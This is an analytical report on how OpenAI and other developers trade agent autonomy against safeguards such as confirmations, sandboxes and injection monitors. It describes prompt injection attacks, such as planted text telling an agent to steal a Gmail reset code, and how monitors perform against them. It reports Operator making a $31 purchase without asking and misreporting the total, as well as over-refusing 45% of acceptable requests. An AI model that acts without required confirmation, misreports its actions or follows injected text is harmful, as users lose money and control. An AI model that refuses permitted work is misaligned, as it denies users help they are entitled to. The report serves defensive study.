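# Autonomy and safeguards in AI agent launches: leading labs and startups compared

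## What determines how much an agent may do alone

An AI agent is software that uses one or more AI models to take actions on a computer, such as clicking through a website, running code, editing files or sending email. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it operate without the user's involvement. Some agents stop before every command, while others work for hours and report at the end.

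These agents come from labs and startups. Labs train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, and sell agents that run on them. The main examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Startups are younger companies or independent projects that build agents mostly on other companies' models. Their products include Manus, a general-purpose agent; Comet, a browser from the search company Perplexity; Browser Use, an open-source tool for automating a browser; the coding agents Devin and Replit Agent; and OpenClaw, an open-source agent for personal computers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that most developers other than the labs and Chinese companies rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. A startup may therefore use the same model that a lab puts in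 its own agent, including any tendency to check with the user that the lab trained into it, but the startup decides how to build the product around that model.

### One order, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to order black running shoes in size 42 for under $120. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which covers the model behind Operator, the company's first browser agent, describes the cycle this starts. The software takes a screenshot of the browser and passes it to the model. The model reasons in writing about the next step, using the current and earlier screenshots, and then issues an action such as a click, a scroll or typing. The cycle repeats with a new screenshot until the model judges the task complete or needs something from the user.

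Most steps in a shoe order are harmless. A wrong size filter takes a few seconds to fix. The last click spends money, so it usually triggers a *confirmation prompt*, a pause in which the agent asks the user to approve an action before taking it. OpenAI trained Operator's model to ask before finishing tasks with outside effects, such as submitting an order or sending an email. These are consequential actions, meaning that they change something outside the conversation. *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, lists purchases, invitations, file edits and changes to sharing settings as actions that may need extra review, because they can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. The boundary is not always clear, since putting shoes in a cart has none of these effects but saving a new delivery address to the shop account arguably does.

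A shop may require a password before checkout. In a *takeover*, the user controls the agent's browser directly, types the password and hands control back. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, the since-withdrawn successor to Operator, paused at logins so that the user could do this. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page, the software took no screenshots while the user was in control, which helped to protect the password. But the browser kept its cookies between sessions, so one login could also give later tasks access to the account.

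The login therefore also affects *permission scope*, meaning the accounts, files, commands and network destinations an agent may use. A shoe order needs one shop account and one means of payment. A user who also connects an inbox so that the agent can look up the size of the last pair gives it access to every other message too. In Atlas, OpenAI's browser, the user can run the agent in a logged-out mode that ignores existing cookies. Even when logged in, the agent cannot download files or reach other apps on the computer, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*.

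The risk also depends on where the browser runs. If it runs on the user's own laptop, a malicious file from a fake shoe shop lands among the user's documents. Developers can avoid this by running the browser in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer or restricted environment that limits what the agent can reach or damage and holds nothing of value.

Finally, an agent may work while the user is away. This is *unattended execution*, whether the user, a schedule or an event started the work. ChatGPT agent could repeat a finished task daily, weekly or monthly. Unattended execution is useful for shopping because a sold-out shoe may come back into stock at three in the morning and sell out again before the user can confirm the purchase. AP2, a payment protocol for agents that Google developed, handles this case with signed instructions. The user sets constraints in advance, such as a budget and the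 allowed means of payment, and the agent may complete a purchase that falls within them. The FIDO Alliance, the standards body that now hosts the protocol, gives limited-availability goods as a typical use.

### Why one safeguard can replace another

The payment limits in AP2 do the job that a prompt at the checkout would otherwise do, and the same kind of exchange is possible among all five design choices. In Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company's engineers split the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. A developer can supervise the agent, which means putting a person in a position to stop bad actions, or contain it, which means limiting what any action can reach. With some simplification:

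expected harm per task = *p* × (1 − *c*) × *D*

Here *p* is the chance that the agent attempts a harmful action, *c* is the share of such attempts that the user catches, and *D* is the damage from an attempt the user misses. Confirmation prompts raise *c*, and unattended execution lowers it. Sandboxes and narrow permissions reduce *D*. Takeover lowers *p* because the user, not the agent, performs the delicate step.

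In an example with invented numbers, one agent works in a browser where the user is logged in to email. It attempts something harmful in one task out of 1,000, the user catches nine in ten of these attempts, and each miss costs $10,000. The expected harm is 0.001 × 0.1 × $10,000, or $1 per task. A second agent attempts harmful actions at the same rate and never asks for approval, but it works in a sandbox with no accounts or valuable files, where the worst outcome is $50 of wasted work. Its expected harm is five cents per task, one-twentieth of the first agent's. If the first user grows tired of prompts and catches only half of the harmful attempts, the first agent's expected harm rises to $5 per task, 100 times the second's.

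Users can tire of permission prompts. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved about 93% of them, and its engineers observed that people pay less attention to each prompt as the number grows. The approval rate does not show how many approvals were mistakes, since most of the requests may have been safe. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent could write to the working folder but had no network access by default, and the number of prompts fell by 84%. An agent can therefore ask for permission much less often because its developer has done more safety engineering.

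Limiting an agent's permissions similarly helps protect against prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page, email or file to make the agent follow their instructions. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent describes an agent that is looking for a restaurant and finds a malicious comment telling it to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to another site. A confirmation prompt might stop this if the user reads it, but the agent can't fetch the code at all if the user never connected Gmail.

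These exchanges have limits. An agent can't buy shoes in an empty sandbox, because the order needs a live shop, an address and a way to pay. A sandbox protects the user's laptop from a fake shop but not their bank balance, so developers of shopping agents have to rely on spending limits or on asking the user for approval. Approval works well for purchases because any buyer can check a price and a shoe size, whereas few people outside software can judge a shell command.

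Sandboxes also vary widely in how much protection they provide. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that isolation has to cover both files and network, because an agent with open network access can send out whatever it can read, and one with free access to files may be able to break out of the sandbox. A sandbox can also cover some of an agent's tools and not others. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but the agent's file tools still run directly on the user's machine.

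### The five levels of autonomy

Engineers have long graded automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely, and the car industry has its own levels for self-driving. AI agents have several competing scales, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts by whether they grade the agent's performance on tasks, the agent's role, or the user's role. Feng and colleagues grade the user's role. The table below lists their five levels, L1 to L5, with a product they placed at each level based on public releases and demos as of June 2025. The last column applies the levels to the shoe order.

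| Level and user's role | Who does what | Example from Feng and colleagues | The shoe order |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | Microsoft Copilot | The user browses the shop and has the agent compare two pairs |
| L2, collaborator | Both plan and act; the user can take control at any point | OpenAI's Operator | The agent fills the cart; the user swaps the color and pays |
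| L3, consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for preferences | Replit Agent | The agent asks whether cushioning or price matters more, then chooses |
| L4, approver | The agent stops only when stuck or before a consequential action | Manus | The agent chooses a pair and asks for a yes before paying |
| L5, observer | The agent does everything; the user can read the log or switch it off | Voyager, a research agent that plays Minecraft | The shoes arrive |

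The step from L3 to L4 is the easiest to miss, because the agent asks the user questions at both levels. An L3 agent asks open questions and uses the answers to shape its work, while an L4 agent has already chosen what to do and asks for a yes or no. An L2 agent must let the user take over, but an L3 agent might only let the user pause it and send it messages.

A single product can also operate at several levels of autonomy. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry records the user taking over (L2), the agent asking for feedback (L3), and the agent continuing when the user didn't answer (L4), though checking out a cart still required the user.

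Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. In a thought experiment, they give an agent one request (explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) and describe how it would handle that request at each of the five levels. The model, tools and computer stay the same, and only the user's role changes. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A program that can only call a calculator, and does so all day without supervision, has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps checking with its user has a lot of agency but little autonomy.

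The claim is more convincing for limiting an agent's autonomy than for extending it. A developer can make any agent stop and ask, however good the model is, but removing the requests for approval does not make a weak agent able to finish the job. In OpenAI's trials of Operator, the model completed a house search with a handful of requirements in only three of ten attempts. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy, and their argument depends only on developers having room to choose below the limit that capability sets. They also think that L5 may be justified in a closed environment where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world. A high level therefore does not by itself make a product dangerous, since the scale describes the user's part in the work and does not account for sandboxing.

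### Capability, default and use

An agent can look autonomous because of what its model can do, what the product allows at release, or what users later switch on.

Capability tests often remove an agent's safeguards. Operator's model completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work. In a sample task that OpenAI published, the instructions told the model that it had full authority to act and that nobody would be watching, so it should not ask for confirmation. In Operator, the same model had to ask before placing an order, so the benchmark score reflects more autonomy than the model had in the product.

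The launch default is how a product behaves on its release date if the user changes no settings. It is the best evidence of the developer's judgment because the developer chose it for everyone.

People using the same product with the same default settings can give an agent quite different amounts of autonomy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed sessions in Claude Code, where users had to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many of them had moved from approving each step to watching the agent work. People who reach 750 sessions are a self-selected group, mostly programmers,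 so the pattern may not apply to shoppers.

Anthropic also reports that the longest uninterrupted stretches of agent work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas one would expect jumps if capability alone were driving it. The company concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang." Duration is a rough measure of autonomy, as Anthropic admits, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner.

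Sometimes one person changes the setting while another person's data is at stake. Agents that companies build inside ChatGPT need human approval by default before they write or change data, but the agent's author can alter this, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*. Developers also decide which settings exist. ChatGPT's standard account-wide menu for connected apps leaves out "Allow all actions", although OpenAI may offer it for an individual app. Two developers can therefore have equally strict defaults but differ in whether someone can switch them off with one click or not at all.

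### What "less cautious" has to mean

Testing whether less cautious developers give their agents more autonomy requires a measure of caution other than how often the agents ask for approval. If developers count as cautious because their agents ask often, the claim is true by definition and provides no evidence about developers. Equating "cautious" with "lab" and "incautious" with "startup" has the same problem, because it assumes the difference that the comparison is meant to find.

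Evidence of a developer's caution therefore has to come from outside the five design choices. It includes testing before release and published evaluations, typically in a system card, which is a developer's report on the tests and safeguards behind a model or product. Testing by outsiders is stronger evidence than either, because the developer is not judging its own work. Staged access, in which a small group gets the product first, limits the harm from problems the tests missed. OpenAI did at least three of these things for Operator. It tested for misuse, model mistakes and severe risks such as autonomous replication, published a system card, and opened the product first to Pro subscribers in the United States.

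The evaluation should cover the whole agent because, as Staufer and colleagues point out, safety-critical behavior comes from planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model. A startup that builds on Claude cannot rely on Claude's system card alone, because Anthropic did not test the startup's tools or settings. The Index reasonably treats sandboxing as a safety feature, but sandboxing is also one of the five design choices, and counting it as both would bring back some of the circularity.

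All of these signs are ambiguous. A limited preview may reflect a shortage of servers, and a long system card is easier to produce for a company with a large safety staff. Careful work may even lead to more autonomy, as when Anthropic's sandbox removed most of the permission prompts. The supposition would fail if careful developers granted as much freedom as careless ones or more, or if a startup with no published tests launched an agent that stops at every purchase.

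Missing information is the hardest part to interpret. Staufer and colleagues worked from public material and correspondence with developers, and they acknowledge that they may have missed internal evaluations. They wrote "None found" where they saw no public information and "None" only where they could confirm that a safeguard was absent. They gave the 30 developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four sent substantive comments. A small company may also test its agent thoroughly without publishing the results. A "None found" entry is therefore fair evidence of poor disclosure but much weaker evidence that the developer did no testing.

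## Operator: OpenAI's supervised browser agent of January 2025

OpenAI released Operator on January 23, 2025, as a research preview, an early version it expected to change based on what it learned from users. At first, only U.S. subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, a $200-a-month plan, could use it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025). OpenAI extended the preview to countries including Canada, India and the United Kingdom in February and to Europe in March, still only for Pro users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025). In July, OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent.

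Operator worked in a browser hosted in an OpenAI data center, not in the user's own. The user could watch it from a web page and take over at any time. The remote browser served as a sandbox and held none of the user's logins until the user supplied them. In Every's *We Tried OpenAI’s New Agent* (2025), reviewers with early access found that Operator could save a login for later tasks if asked.

OpenAI also blocked Operator from visiting many gambling sites, adult sites, and drug and gun retailers. Every's reviewers found YouTube and Figma blocked too, for legal or performance reasons. Within those limits, users could start several tasks in separate conversations and leave most of them running. Operator therefore needed supervision only at certain points, which OpenAI had to choose.

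### How OpenAI sorted tasks and actions

According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company considered the goals a user might have ("tasks") and the steps the model might take toward them ("actions"). It sorted both by how much they could harm the user or others and by how easily someone could reverse the result.

The Operator system card gives buying a pair of shoes as an example. The wrong pair would annoy the customer, so OpenAI required a safeguard at the purchase. OpenAI considered stock trading too risky for any prompt to make safe, so it barred Operator from trading stocks. The table shows the resulting safeguards.

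| Safeguard | Where it applied | Examples | The user's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Intermediate steps | Searching, adding items to a cart | Can watch or step in |
| Confirmation prompt | The final step of a task with outside effects | Placing an order, sending an email, deleting a calendar event | Approves or rejects |
| Takeover | Sensitive input and bot checks | Passwords, card numbers, CAPTCHAs | Performs the step |
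| Watch mode | Particularly sensitive sites | Email, financial services | Stays on the page |
| Refusal | Tasks with the highest risk | Bank transfers, stock trades, decisions on job applications | Does the task without Operator |

OpenAI's card mentions 20 categories of risky action but does not list them. Some of the detail is in the system prompt, the instructions the model received before every task. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) contains extracts from a copy obtained by Johann Rehberger, a security researcher. The prompt instructed the model not to ask before adding items to a cart, so the user was asked once about the full cart rather than about each item. It also instructed the model to refuse anything involving alcohol or cigarettes, which ruled out some ordinary grocery orders.

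Operator introduced takeover and the stricter watch mode to OpenAI's products, and ChatGPT agent later kept takeover. In watch mode, which applied on sites such as Gmail, Operator paused as soon as the user became inactive or left the page. The user could then choose, in a notice, to keep the task paused or to monitor it. This gave the user a chance to catch mistakes between confirmation prompts, such as the agent opening the wrong message. But software can't tell whether a user who stays on the page is paying attention.

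### What the tests measured

OpenAI first ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have undone eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were irreversible to some degree or possibly severe: the model emailed the wrong person, twice removed labels from emails in bulk, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, and ordered a wrong item in a food delivery.

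Press coverage sometimes blurred this distinction. Keegan, in *OpenAI's "Operator" is here to slowly take over your computer*, reported a "consequential mistake" in 13% of tasks, though the figure for serious errors was 5%. Even the 5% is a rough estimate, since five errors in 100 prompts are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Three of the five errors involved email, so someone who used Operator mainly for email might have seen more serious errors.

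The main test of the safeguards measured confirmation recall, meaning how often the model asked for confirmation when it should have. Recall averaged 92% on 607 tasks across the 20 risk categories. If purchases matched that average and a person had Operator place one order a week, about four orders a year would go through without a prompt. OpenAI did not publish recall for each category, so the average may hide large differences between them. It also did not report how often the model asked unnecessarily. Recall does not measure this, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100% despite being useless.

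In May 2025 OpenAI replaced the first model, built on GPT-4o, with one built on its newer reasoning model o3. OpenAI (2025) reported in an addendum to the o3 system card that recall on the same test rose to 94%, and that the new model asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in the set.

OpenAI generated a synthetic test set of tasks that Operator was supposed to decline, such as banking, and the model refused 94% of them. A confirmation prompt or watch mode might still have stopped the agent later in the other 6%.

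A separate model monitored the screen for prompt injection and paused Operator when it detected a suspected attack. The monitor had 99% recall on 77 attempts from red-teaming sessions, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. It missed one borderline case, which did not fool Operator. Without the monitor, the main model was susceptible in 23% of 31 test scenarios, down from 62% before any mitigation, although OpenAI's manual review found only one of the remaining cases truly concerning.

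After one red-teaming session produced new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a single day. The 99% figure applies to attacks OpenAI already knew about, so the 79% may be a better guide to how the monitor would perform against the next new attack.

The monitor also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. These false alarms add up because browser tasks involve many screens. Keegan counted 152 steps in one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a grammar quiz. If each step produced one screen and false alarms fell at random, a task of that length would have about a 40% chance of at least one needless pause. In practice, false alarms probably cluster on certain pages, so many users would see none and a few would see many.

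OpenAI first had staff probe a version of Operator with no safeguards, then gave outside testers in 20 countries access to a version with initial ones. The testers avoided tasks that could cause real harm and sometimes built mock websites instead, so OpenAI acknowledged that their findings might not capture the worst risks. It gave this as a reason for starting with a small group of users. Judged on evidence outside the five design choices, this was a cautious launch.

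### The claim of a 90% reduction

OpenAI also states that confirmations reduced the risk from model mistakes by about 90%. It does not explain how it tested or calculated this. The figure is close to the 92% recall, so OpenAI may have counted nearly every prompt as a prevented mistake.

A prompt prevents a mistake only if the model asks and the user then notices the problem. The share of harmful attempts that the user catches, *c* in the formula for expected harm, is therefore roughly:

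*c* = *r* × *v*

Here *r* is confirmation recall and *v* is the share of bad actions that users recognize and reject when asked. With *r* at 92%, *c* reaches 90% only if *v* is about 98%. If users caught only half of the bad actions they were asked about, confirmations would prevent 46% of the harm, and the five serious errors per 100 tasks would fall to 2.7, compared with 0.5 if *c* were 90%.

Even this is generous, because it assumes that every serious error involves an action that calls for a prompt, and that the model prompts the user as reliably when it misreads a page as when it doesn't. If it mistakes the button that places an order for one that shows the total, it has no basis for prompting the user.

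How many mistakes users notice depends partly on the confirmation prompt. In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator reports that it has selected all the emails under a label called GitHub Notifications and asks whether to delete them. It might well have asked the same question if it had selected other emails by accident, so the user would have to check the browser window to be sure. Users also can't catch a wrong date on a medication reminder if neither the prompt nor the visible page includes the date.

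Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who writes a newsletter on AI, accepted that confirmations would prevent most mistakes that matter while reducing the time saved, but he expected people to check less after each success. After five correct grocery orders, he suggested, a user might only glance at the total, and by the 11th or 20th might not look at all. This is only a prediction, but it fits what Anthropic's engineers observed about permission prompts in Claude Code.

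### A dozen eggs for $31

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post journalist, asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He gave it his address and logged in to grocery services, as he recounted in an article that the NZ Herald republished. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. It moved to Instacart instead, and he walked away from his computer.

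A few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, plus delivery, service, bag and priority fees and a $3 tip. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, lists the case as Incident 1028, dated February 7, with a total of $31.43.

OpenAI had described its safeguards as layers, each of which would reduce the risk that the others left. In this case, only the confirmation prompt could have stopped the purchase, and Operator did not ask for confirmation. Takeover had worked as designed when Fowler typed his own passwords, but his accounts contained saved credit cards, so Operator did not need to ask him for a card number at the checkout. Watch mode evidently did not cover Instacart, because Operator carried on after he left. Buying eggs was also not a task that called for refusal.

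A confirmation prompt might not have given Fowler the right information. Operator later misreported the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout page obscured some of the fees. In another of his tests, it missed a minus sign and presented a $13 monthly saving on his internet plan as a plan costing $13 a month. A user who approves a purchase based on the agent's summary has to trust that the agent read the page correctly.

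OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". It promised stricter requirements for transactions and better detection of ambiguous requests. One incident can't show how often Operator skipped confirmations, but the failure was unsurprising, since a recall of 92% means that the model didn't ask for confirmation in 8% of the test cases that required it.

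### The price of supervision

Operator also declined many harmless requests. On a standard test developed for ChatGPT, it wrongly refused 45% of acceptable requests, compared with 10% for GPT-4o (not_overrefuse scores of 55% and 90%). The test uses conversational requests, so it does not show how often Operator refused browser tasks such as shopping. OpenAI said it had tuned the first release to be especially cautious. On a separate test of agent tasks, OpenAI reported that over-refusals fell from 30% to 13% with the o3 version in May, while confirmation recall improved.

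Reviewers complained more about the time Operator took. Rachel Metz of Bloomberg, quoted in Futurism, wrote that she had to monitor it "the entire time". Operator got her ice cream delivered, with some guidance and permission, but muddled schedule details in a spreadsheet. Keegan expected that users would spend longer "babysitting" the agent than doing the task themselves. Another Futurism article argued that confirmations undercut the idea of an agent acting on someone's behalf. It also quoted a Reddit user who found Operator "simply too slow" and was annoyed that it didn't ask for help when it clearly needed it.

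Some of these complaints are not about safeguards. Much of the delay came from the model working through websites one screenshot at a time, and removing every prompt would not have sped that up. Fowler's review is the most useful here because he objected both to the constant pausing and to Operator's failure to pause once when it should have. Most of the pauses he described were requests for logins and other information, which Operator would have needed under any confirmation policy. Every's reviewers had a better experience with research, where little could go wrong. Operator worked for more than 20 minutes on the history of Spotify's yearly listening summaries, with occasional encouragement.

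In a more systematic test, *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) had 31 participants try representative tasks on Operator and Manus. Participants were generally impressed, but the agents often did not match their expectations of what an agent could do and lacked the awareness of their own limits needed for good collaboration. Confirmation recall doesn't measure this problem, because an agent can ask before every purchase and still fail to detect that it is stuck.

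### Handing the oversight to developers

On March 11, 2025, OpenAI made Operator's model available through its API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) describes this release as a research preview for selected developers in the upper usage tiers. The model, now called computer-use-preview, still chose each action, but the developer's code carried it out.

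OpenAI therefore no longer ran the browser, although most of Operator's safeguards had depended on its doing so. Developers could connect the model to a browser or to a Windows, Mac or Linux desktop. OpenAI supplied a container to isolate the agent and recommended using it, but did not require it. The model could still ask for confirmation, but the original version of OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, warned that this was "not fully reliable" and told developers to have a person confirm actions with real-world consequences. It also discouraged trusting the model in fully logged-in environments, even though Operator's customers were logging in to shops and email accounts every day.

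The API kept some automatic checks for malicious instructions on the screen, websites unrelated to the task, and sensitive websites. The two website checks needed the page's address, which developers could choose not to send. When a check raised a warning, the developer's code had to acknowledge it before the agent could continue. OpenAI instructed developers to pass the warning to the end user and, on sensitive sites, to make sure the user was watching, which in effect required them to build their own watch mode.

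Acknowledging a warning did not prove that a person had seen it. Steel, a company that hosts browsers for agents, publishes sample code that acknowledges every warning automatically by default. Steel's *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use* calls this suitable for a starter project but advises developers to switch it off and involve a person in production. A developer who ignored that advice could build an agent on Operator's model without any person responding to OpenAI's warnings.

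In an addition to the system card, OpenAI warned that developers could change the model's standing instructions, making its restrictions easier to get around, and that a successful prompt injection could do more damage on a local computer than in a remote browser. It did more red teaming on these risks and expanded its monitoring for misuse. But when Operator moved to the o3 model in May, the API kept the older model, so outside developers did not get the improvement in confirmations.

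OpenAI has since deprecated the preview tool, and the newer edition of its *Computer use* guide gives developers a more detailed policy to adopt. Deletions, messages and financial transactions need confirmation every time. The user must take over for the last step of a password change. The original Operator always required the user to take over to log in to a site, but the new policy lets the agent log in without asking again if the user approved it in the original request. CAPTCHAs, which also used to require a takeover, now need confirmation instead. The guide advises developers to treat these rules as part of their product's design and leaves them to write the code that enforces them.

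## From ChatGPT agent to ChatGPT Work: OpenAI's later launches

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025. It combined Operator's remote browser with deep research, a ChatGPT feature that reads many web sources and writes a report. OpenAI had first offered Operator only to Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month. ChatGPT agent was available to Pro, Plus and Team subscribers on the first day, and the cheapest of these plans cost $20 a month. OpenAI added it to Enterprise and Edu plans on August 8. In Enterprise workspaces, it was off until an owner turned it on.

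### More tools, and limits on them

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent had two tools that Operator lacked. A terminal, which runs typed commands, let it execute code, analyze data and build slides and spreadsheets. Connectors let it read accounts such as Google Drive without going through a website. OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection could do more damage to an agent with several tools.

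OpenAI therefore restricted the terminal to GET requests, which browsers use to fetch pages, and only for downloading images or certain datasets, such as commonly used government ones. Restricting the destinations matters because a GET request can still carry stolen data in the web address. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory, which stores details from past conversations, so that an attacker could not trick the agent into revealing them. It said it might revisit both restrictions after launch.

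ChatGPT agent kept Operator's confirmation prompts and watch mode. Once the agent entered a sensitive site, such as a logged-in email or bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task. But it covered only the visual browser, so users did not have to watch when the agent read the same inbox through a connector.

Users could also schedule ChatGPT agent to repeat whole browser tasks. OpenAI had introduced scheduled prompts in January 2025 with a feature called Tasks, and the examples in Fortune (2025) were a daily reminder to practice guitar and a summary of financial news. If a scheduled agent task reached a site under watch mode, it would presumably have waited for the user to come back. The subscription plan also limited unattended use. Plus subscribers had 40 agent messages a month, and OpenAI counted each scheduled run as one, so a daily task used about 30 of them.

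The AI Agent Index rated ChatGPT agent L2 to L4 because the user could take over the browser and the agent could sometimes continue when a question went unanswered. Continuing is reasonable if the question is about an aisle or window seat, which the user can change later, but it would be dangerous for a purchase, which still needed the user.

### How ChatGPT agent scored against Operator

OpenAI published results for ChatGPT agent next to those for both versions of Operator. Higher is better in every row.

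| Test | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation recall | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refusing high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions on web pages | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Resisting theft of data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Resisting theft of data the agent would have to fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |

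The recall figures for Operator are slightly lower than the 92% and 94% that OpenAI published earlier, and the new card does not explain the difference. The three models scored almost the same on this test. If OpenAI used the same 607 tasks as before, ChatGPT agent missed about seven more confirmations than Operator on o3, which could easily be due to chance. OpenAI also considers 91.0% an underestimate, because the test counted many correct responses as failures.

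A new breakdown for critical actions is more informative. ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before 100.0% of financial transactions and permission changes, for example on shared documents, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. Most of the missed confirmations therefore involved less serious actions, a detail missing from Operator's average. These results suggest that purchases without confirmation, like Operator's $31 egg order, should have become very rare.

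ChatGPT agent failed to refuse 11% of high-stakes financial requests, such as transfers between accounts, compared with 2% for Operator on o3. A confirmation prompt might still have stopped the transfer. But OpenAI had reserved refusal for tasks it considered too risky even with the user's approval, so good confirmation recall does not fully make up for the decline in refusals.

ChatGPT agent was better than either version of Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions, but worse than the o3 version at resisting data theft, even though it could access more data. It failed to resist a third of the attacks that tried to make it fetch sensitive information. These tests measured the model alone. OpenAI also ran automated monitors and filters, but gave no figures for them this time.

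OpenAI also manually checked the agent on eight tasks in which it might share sensitive data by mistake, and it passed all eight. This is weak evidence, because an agent that leaked data in one out of ten such tasks would still pass all eight 43% of the time. In more substantial outside testing, several cybersecurity organizations attacked the agent with prompt injections before release. OpenAI applied its safeguards for models that might help a novice create biological weapons, although it had no definitive evidence that this model could.

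### Atlas: an agent in the user's own browser

On October 21, 2025, OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser for Mac, with a preview of agent mode for Plus, Pro and Business users. The agent now worked in the user's everyday browser, which might already be logged in to shops, email and workplace accounts. The remote browsers of Operator and ChatGPT agent had started without these logins.

OpenAI made up for part of this lost protection by limiting what the agent could do. According to *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or use other apps. It paused on some sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would not stop every attack and recommended the logged-out mode to reduce the risk, but left that choice to users.

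Atlas was not much use for unattended work. Automated tasks tended to stop after a few minutes when Ars Technica tested agent mode, according to *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026).

OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it would shut down its Atlas browser on August 9. The browser no longer receives updates, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*. Its agent functions moved to ChatGPT's desktop app, which has a built-in browser, and to an extension for Chrome. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the agent can download files in the built-in browser, which it could not do in Atlas. But the built-in browser keeps its logins separate from Chrome's. OpenAI also has the agent ask for permission before it interacts with a website, and again before it makes a purchase or shares personal information.

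### Codex: a sandbox first, then approvals

With Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI relied on containment much more than on supervision. Codex began working in the cloud in 2025. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two phases for each cloud task. During setup, an isolated container on OpenAI's servers can use the network to install the software a project needs. The system then removes any stored passwords and keys, and the agent starts work, offline by default. Malicious text in the project's files might still mislead the agent, but the agent would have no stored keys to steal and no connection for sending data out. A user can therefore leave it alone for a long time with little risk beyond bad code.

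On the user's own computer, Codex can by default read files, make edits and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but it asks before editing anything outside the folder or using the network. For folders without version control, which lets programmers restore earlier versions of files, OpenAI recommends a read-only mode in which Codex asks before every edit. Codex also searches a stored index of the web instead of live pages, which makes it harder for an attacker to plant instructions. When Codex uses a connected tool, it always asks before taking an action labeled as destructive, but this protection depends on the tool's developer having applied the label.

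Users can turn on full access, which removes both the sandbox and the approvals. One of the commands for it is called "yolo". OpenAI advises against using full access.

### A second model takes over approvals

Many OpenAI staff found the approval prompts tiresome enough to work around them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal users had told Codex to allow every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything a program can do. One configuration file always allowed the command that starts another copy of Codex with no restrictions.

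In April 2026, OpenAI released auto-review, a form of automated action review in which a separate Codex agent, instead of the user, decides whether to approve requests to leave the sandbox. Anthropic has a similar system for Claude Code. OpenAI's reviewer considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. Under OpenAI's standard policy, it can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions, can approve high-risk ones only with enough evidence that the user authorized them, and always denies critical ones. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run.

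OpenAI illustrated the effect with 10,000 actions from its internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after three. With manual approval, the user would have been interrupted 720 times instead of three.

An approval rate of 99% does not show that the reviewer makes good decisions. OpenAI measured it on actions that users themselves had approved, so it mainly shows that auto-review rarely gets in the way. The tests on dangerous actions, most of them synthetic, are better evidence:

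- The reviewer blocked 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. With destructive deletions and data tampering included, the figure fell to 90.2%, although OpenAI judged that most of the misses were not serious.
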